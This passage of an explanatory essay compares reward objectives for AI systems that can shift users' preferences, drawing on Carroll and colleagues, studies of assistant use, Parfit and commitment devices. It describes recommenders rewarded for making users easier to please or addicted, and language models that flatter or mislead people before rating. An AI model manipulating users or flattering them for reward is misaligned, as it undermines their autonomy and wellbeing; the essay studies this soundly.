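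| Natural shifts | Uses the preferences people would have developed anyway, so they can grow | Can't aim for anything better than that growth, and can still change people |
| Constrained real-time | Rules out influence altogether | Rules out helpful influence too, and may leave little to do |
| Myopic | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
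| Privileged | If one set of preferences is right, it should decide | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | No self ends up worse off than without the system | One self can block everything |

We can compare their behaviour in a third example, where a recommender can serve clickbait. A trusting user enjoys it at first, then becomes disillusioned and gets less from later recommendations.

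| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Shows the videos | Leaves him alone | Avoids it until the last step |
| Final | Shows the videos | Pushes him until the last step | Avoids it |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Serves it |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Serves it |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Avoids it |
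| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Serves it while the user is trusting |
| Privileged (original self) | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Serves it |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Avoids it |

Natural shifts reward fails with Derek because it scores every step by the preferences he would have had without the assistant. He would have remained ambitious without writing, so the assistant pushes him.

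Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD do well in all three examples by choosing inaction each time, but they would also leave Diana on the couch.

Under simplifying assumptions, Carroll and colleagues match some of these objectives to existing systems. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time is close to real-time reward, because users click on what they want at that moment. It is rewarded for making users easier to please, much as the stability reward rewards a robot for making its partner predictable. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of complete answers. If each word counts as a step, this is close to final reward, and a model can raise its score by flattering or misleading the person before they rate the answer. The same training is closer to myopic reward if each answer counts as one step.

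### Planning further ahead

A designer can prevent some kinds of influence by limiting how far ahead a system plans. A system that plans one step ahead can't plan to build a habit over several weeks, and one that plans two steps ahead doesn't influence Bob under real-time reward.

But clickbait brings the system reward immediately. With a longer horizon, the system can account for disillusioned users getting less from it later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon could also give the system an incentive to get users addicted. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influencing the user is worthwhile over horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not over shorter or longer ones.

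They prove a more general result about long horizons. It covers finite situations without chance, where the person has two possible cognitive states and one action moves them permanently from the first to the second. If the long-run average real-time reward per step can be higher after the change than it ever could be without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes the person.

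This is because the system loses points for the person's objection only once, but gains points at every step afterward. If the system loses 1,000 points for changing someone and then gains 1 extra point per step, it makes up the loss after 1,000 steps. A stronger objection only increases the number of steps this takes.

Bob falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the videos stop, but the arithmetic is similar. Compared with leaving him alone, the first showing loses 110 points and each later one gains 90, so the videos produce a higher total from the third step on. The designer could protect Bob by making later rewards count for less. Over an unlimited horizon, though, each step would have to count for no more than 55% as much as the step before, and a system that discounted the future so heavily would be little use for long-term help.

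It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and its developers keep retraining the predictions on the results. The recommender considers only one choice at a time, but if its predictions are good enough, repeated retraining leads it to the same policy as planning for the whole session.

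### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD allows influence that all of a person's present and possible future selves would welcome. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. So under ParetoUD, an assistant can encourage either career.

Bob's selves don't agree like this. Over three steps, his original self gives inaction 30 points. Showing the videos even once would reduce that score to −80, so his original self blocks it.

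Every self that the system could produce has a veto, including those it could produce only by manipulation. Suppose the recommender could also show Bob careful news reports, which he would score at 20 a step and his conspiracy-theorist self would score at −150. That self would veto the news because it scores inaction higher, at −100, even though Bob has never been a conspiracy theorist and won't become one unless the system manipulates him. A designer could deny the veto to selves that only manipulation would create, but would first have to define manipulation.

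The veto also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If Alice asks for fast food and the assistant does nothing, it has refused her order, as her first instruction required. Treating inaction as the safe choice therefore favors her earlier instruction without considering why she is asking now. A recommender may have no neutral choice, because any list of items can affect the user. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues counted showing news chosen by other users' votes as inaction, and they admit that this was somewhat arbitrary. They reply that the idea is still useful for analysis, and that designers should be especially careful where they can't say what inaction would be.

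*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting how far a system may shift people's preferences from a baseline, which can depend on the setting. For example, a designer could compare an educational assistant with a human tutor, since a tutor is supposed to change what a student cares about. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the paper suggests comparing what people choose in a fixed situation.

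### What assistants already change

Assistants may change people's preferences without being trained to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people used AI every day for a month. Some had personal conversations, some had non-personal ones, and others chose their own topics.

| Conversations | Would choose AI for personal matters, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
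| Own choice of topic | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Across all the groups, the share of participants who would choose a human listener fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. This change may not be bad, because some participants may have learned that AI was more helpful than they expected. That would change their choice of listener without changing what they wanted from one. Others may have got used to AI, and the percentages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

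In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some of the models drew on earlier conversations or on a survey about the user, and others weren't personalized. Several changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use, although personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Removing personalization would therefore eliminate only part of the models' influence.

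Some preferences seem fairly stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. By 2025, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, but 92.0% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. Seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree. The descriptions were also about AI's behaviour, so they provide little evidence about whether people like Alice keep the same aims for their own lives.

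### Legitimate changes

Designers need a way to tell welcome influence from unwelcome influence. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They also stress *meta-preferences*, or preferences about one's own preferences, such as wishing to want less junk food. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their model cannot directly represent meta-preferences.

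In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement is a reason not to always protect a person's initial preference, and not to assume that inaction is harmless.

A natural test is to look at how the preference changed, whatever the person ended up wanting. If Alice reads about nutrition, argues with her doctor and decides to relax her diet, she directed the process and could have stopped at any point. If the assistant keeps reassuring her because reassurance raises its score, she doesn't know what it is doing and has no reason to stop it.

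This test leaves many cases unclear. People rarely choose every influence on their tastes, and they often pick up tastes from friends without noticing. Self-binding is even harder to judge. When Alice told the assistant to refuse her, she deliberately made it harder to change course later. A test that required people to be able to stop at any moment would rule out the help she asked for.

Another approach is to ask the person. Carroll and colleagues cite a proposal that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges themselves better off afterwards. But manipulated people can also judge themselves better off, as Alice does in the second version of the story. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's stricter version requires the person to agree both before and after. This would protect Alice, whose earlier self would be horrified, but it would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana.

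### Wishes that have passed

The rule of serving initial preferences assumes that a past wish still gives some reason to act on it now. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks whether it does. He calls some desires conditional on their own persistence. For example, someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably means "if I still feel like it". Alice's instruction did not depend on her continuing to want it, because she gave it for the times when she would no longer want to follow it.

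Even an unconditional wish may stop counting once the person no longer has it. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice, paying regularly into a fund, and then losing interest because of a new passion. He doubts that he would have to keep paying. He also gives an example from his own life, which Carroll and colleagues adapted into their example of Derek. From age 7 to 24, he most wanted to be a poet, regardless of what he might want later. He still thinks poetry is worthwhile but no longer wants to write it, and he says most people would find it hard to believe that he has a strong reason to write poems now.

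Parfit treats a loss of interest differently from a change in what someone thinks is worth wanting. If Alice now believes her old diet was a mistake, she can reasonably ignore her earlier wish, unless she sees the change as a corruption of her values. If she is only tempted, she hasn't changed her judgment, so she doesn't have this reason to ignore the wish.

The argument gives less guidance when the assistant caused the change. Parfit asks what someone has reason to do, and he gives priority to the values they hold now, which in this case are the values the assistant altered. Even if Alice is right to act on them, the assistant may not have been entitled to produce them.

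Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives past wishes more weight. It treats a person's current self as deciding for a group that includes their past and future selves. The current self may favour its own values a little, but it might also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. If Alice has followed her diet for six months, her past self might have a claim on what she chooses now. Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of the different selves' values. Carroll and colleagues object that it is unclear how to choose the weights, and that choosing new ones for each decision could lead to inconsistent plans.

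### Helping people bind themselves

Temptation often follows a pattern that an assistant could use. Parfit points out that people care less about rewards that come later, and that their concern falls fastest over the near future. A simple formula with this property divides a reward's value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose a burger is worth 10 to Alice when she eats it, and skipping it gives her a health benefit worth 30 five days later.

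| When Alice decides | Value of the burger | Value of skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before | 10 ÷ 11 = 0.9 | 30 ÷ 16 = 1.9 |
| Two days before | 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3 | 30 ÷ 8 = 3.8 |
| One day before | 10 ÷ 2 = 5.0 | 30 ÷ 7 = 4.3 |
| At dinner | 10 ÷ 1 = 10.0 | 30 ÷ 6 = 5.0 |

Until about a day and a half before dinner, she plans to skip the burger, but then she changes her mind. If she instead discounted the future at a constant 10% per day, she would always prefer to skip it.

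An assistant could therefore ask what she wants for dinner in ten days. She will choose the healthy meal if she is only tempted now, and the burger if she has really changed her mind.

Carroll and colleagues trace this problem through economics. Robert Strotz suggested in 1955 that people can respond to their own inconsistency by binding themselves, or by making only plans they will later be willing to follow. Thomas Schelling studied how people enforce rules on themselves, often with someone else's help. These writers mostly discussed cases such as smoking, where it was clear which self was right, but an assistant that helps people enforce their own rules won't always know which self is right.

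The assistant may also be unable to keep its promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back is impossible or carries a penalty. An assistant's refusal barely hinders Alice, because she can order the food herself. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar point about commitment devices that rely on changing an agent's internal settings, since the user could shut the agent down. The assistant also has to remember the rule. *Empty Commitments* (2026) treats a promise about a later session as unanchored unless the agent writes it to memory in the same turn. An assistant that says "I'll refuse from now on" without saving that promise may take the order the next day.

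Stronger commitments are more dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that they can leave people with no way out when the stakes are high. If Alice's blood sugar fell dangerously low, an assistant that refused to order a sugary drink could seriously harm her. She probably wasn't thinking of such an emergency when she gave the instruction.

A waiting period would be a reasonable compromise. Alice could cancel her rule at any time, but the change would take effect two days later, with an exception for emergencies. With the numbers above, she wouldn't cancel the rule just to get a burger, because two days before any dinner she still prefers to skip the burger. If she had really changed her mind, she would have to wait only two days. She should choose the length of the delay herself when she sets the rule, because the assistant might otherwise apply its own preference between sooner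 and later rewards. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) found that prompts could push some models toward later rewards, and that the models adapted only partly to different kinds of people.

The delay wouldn't protect her from an assistant that had spent months soothing her worries, because she would still want the fast food two days later. The developers would have to prevent that earlier, by not training the assistant to maximize her satisfaction.
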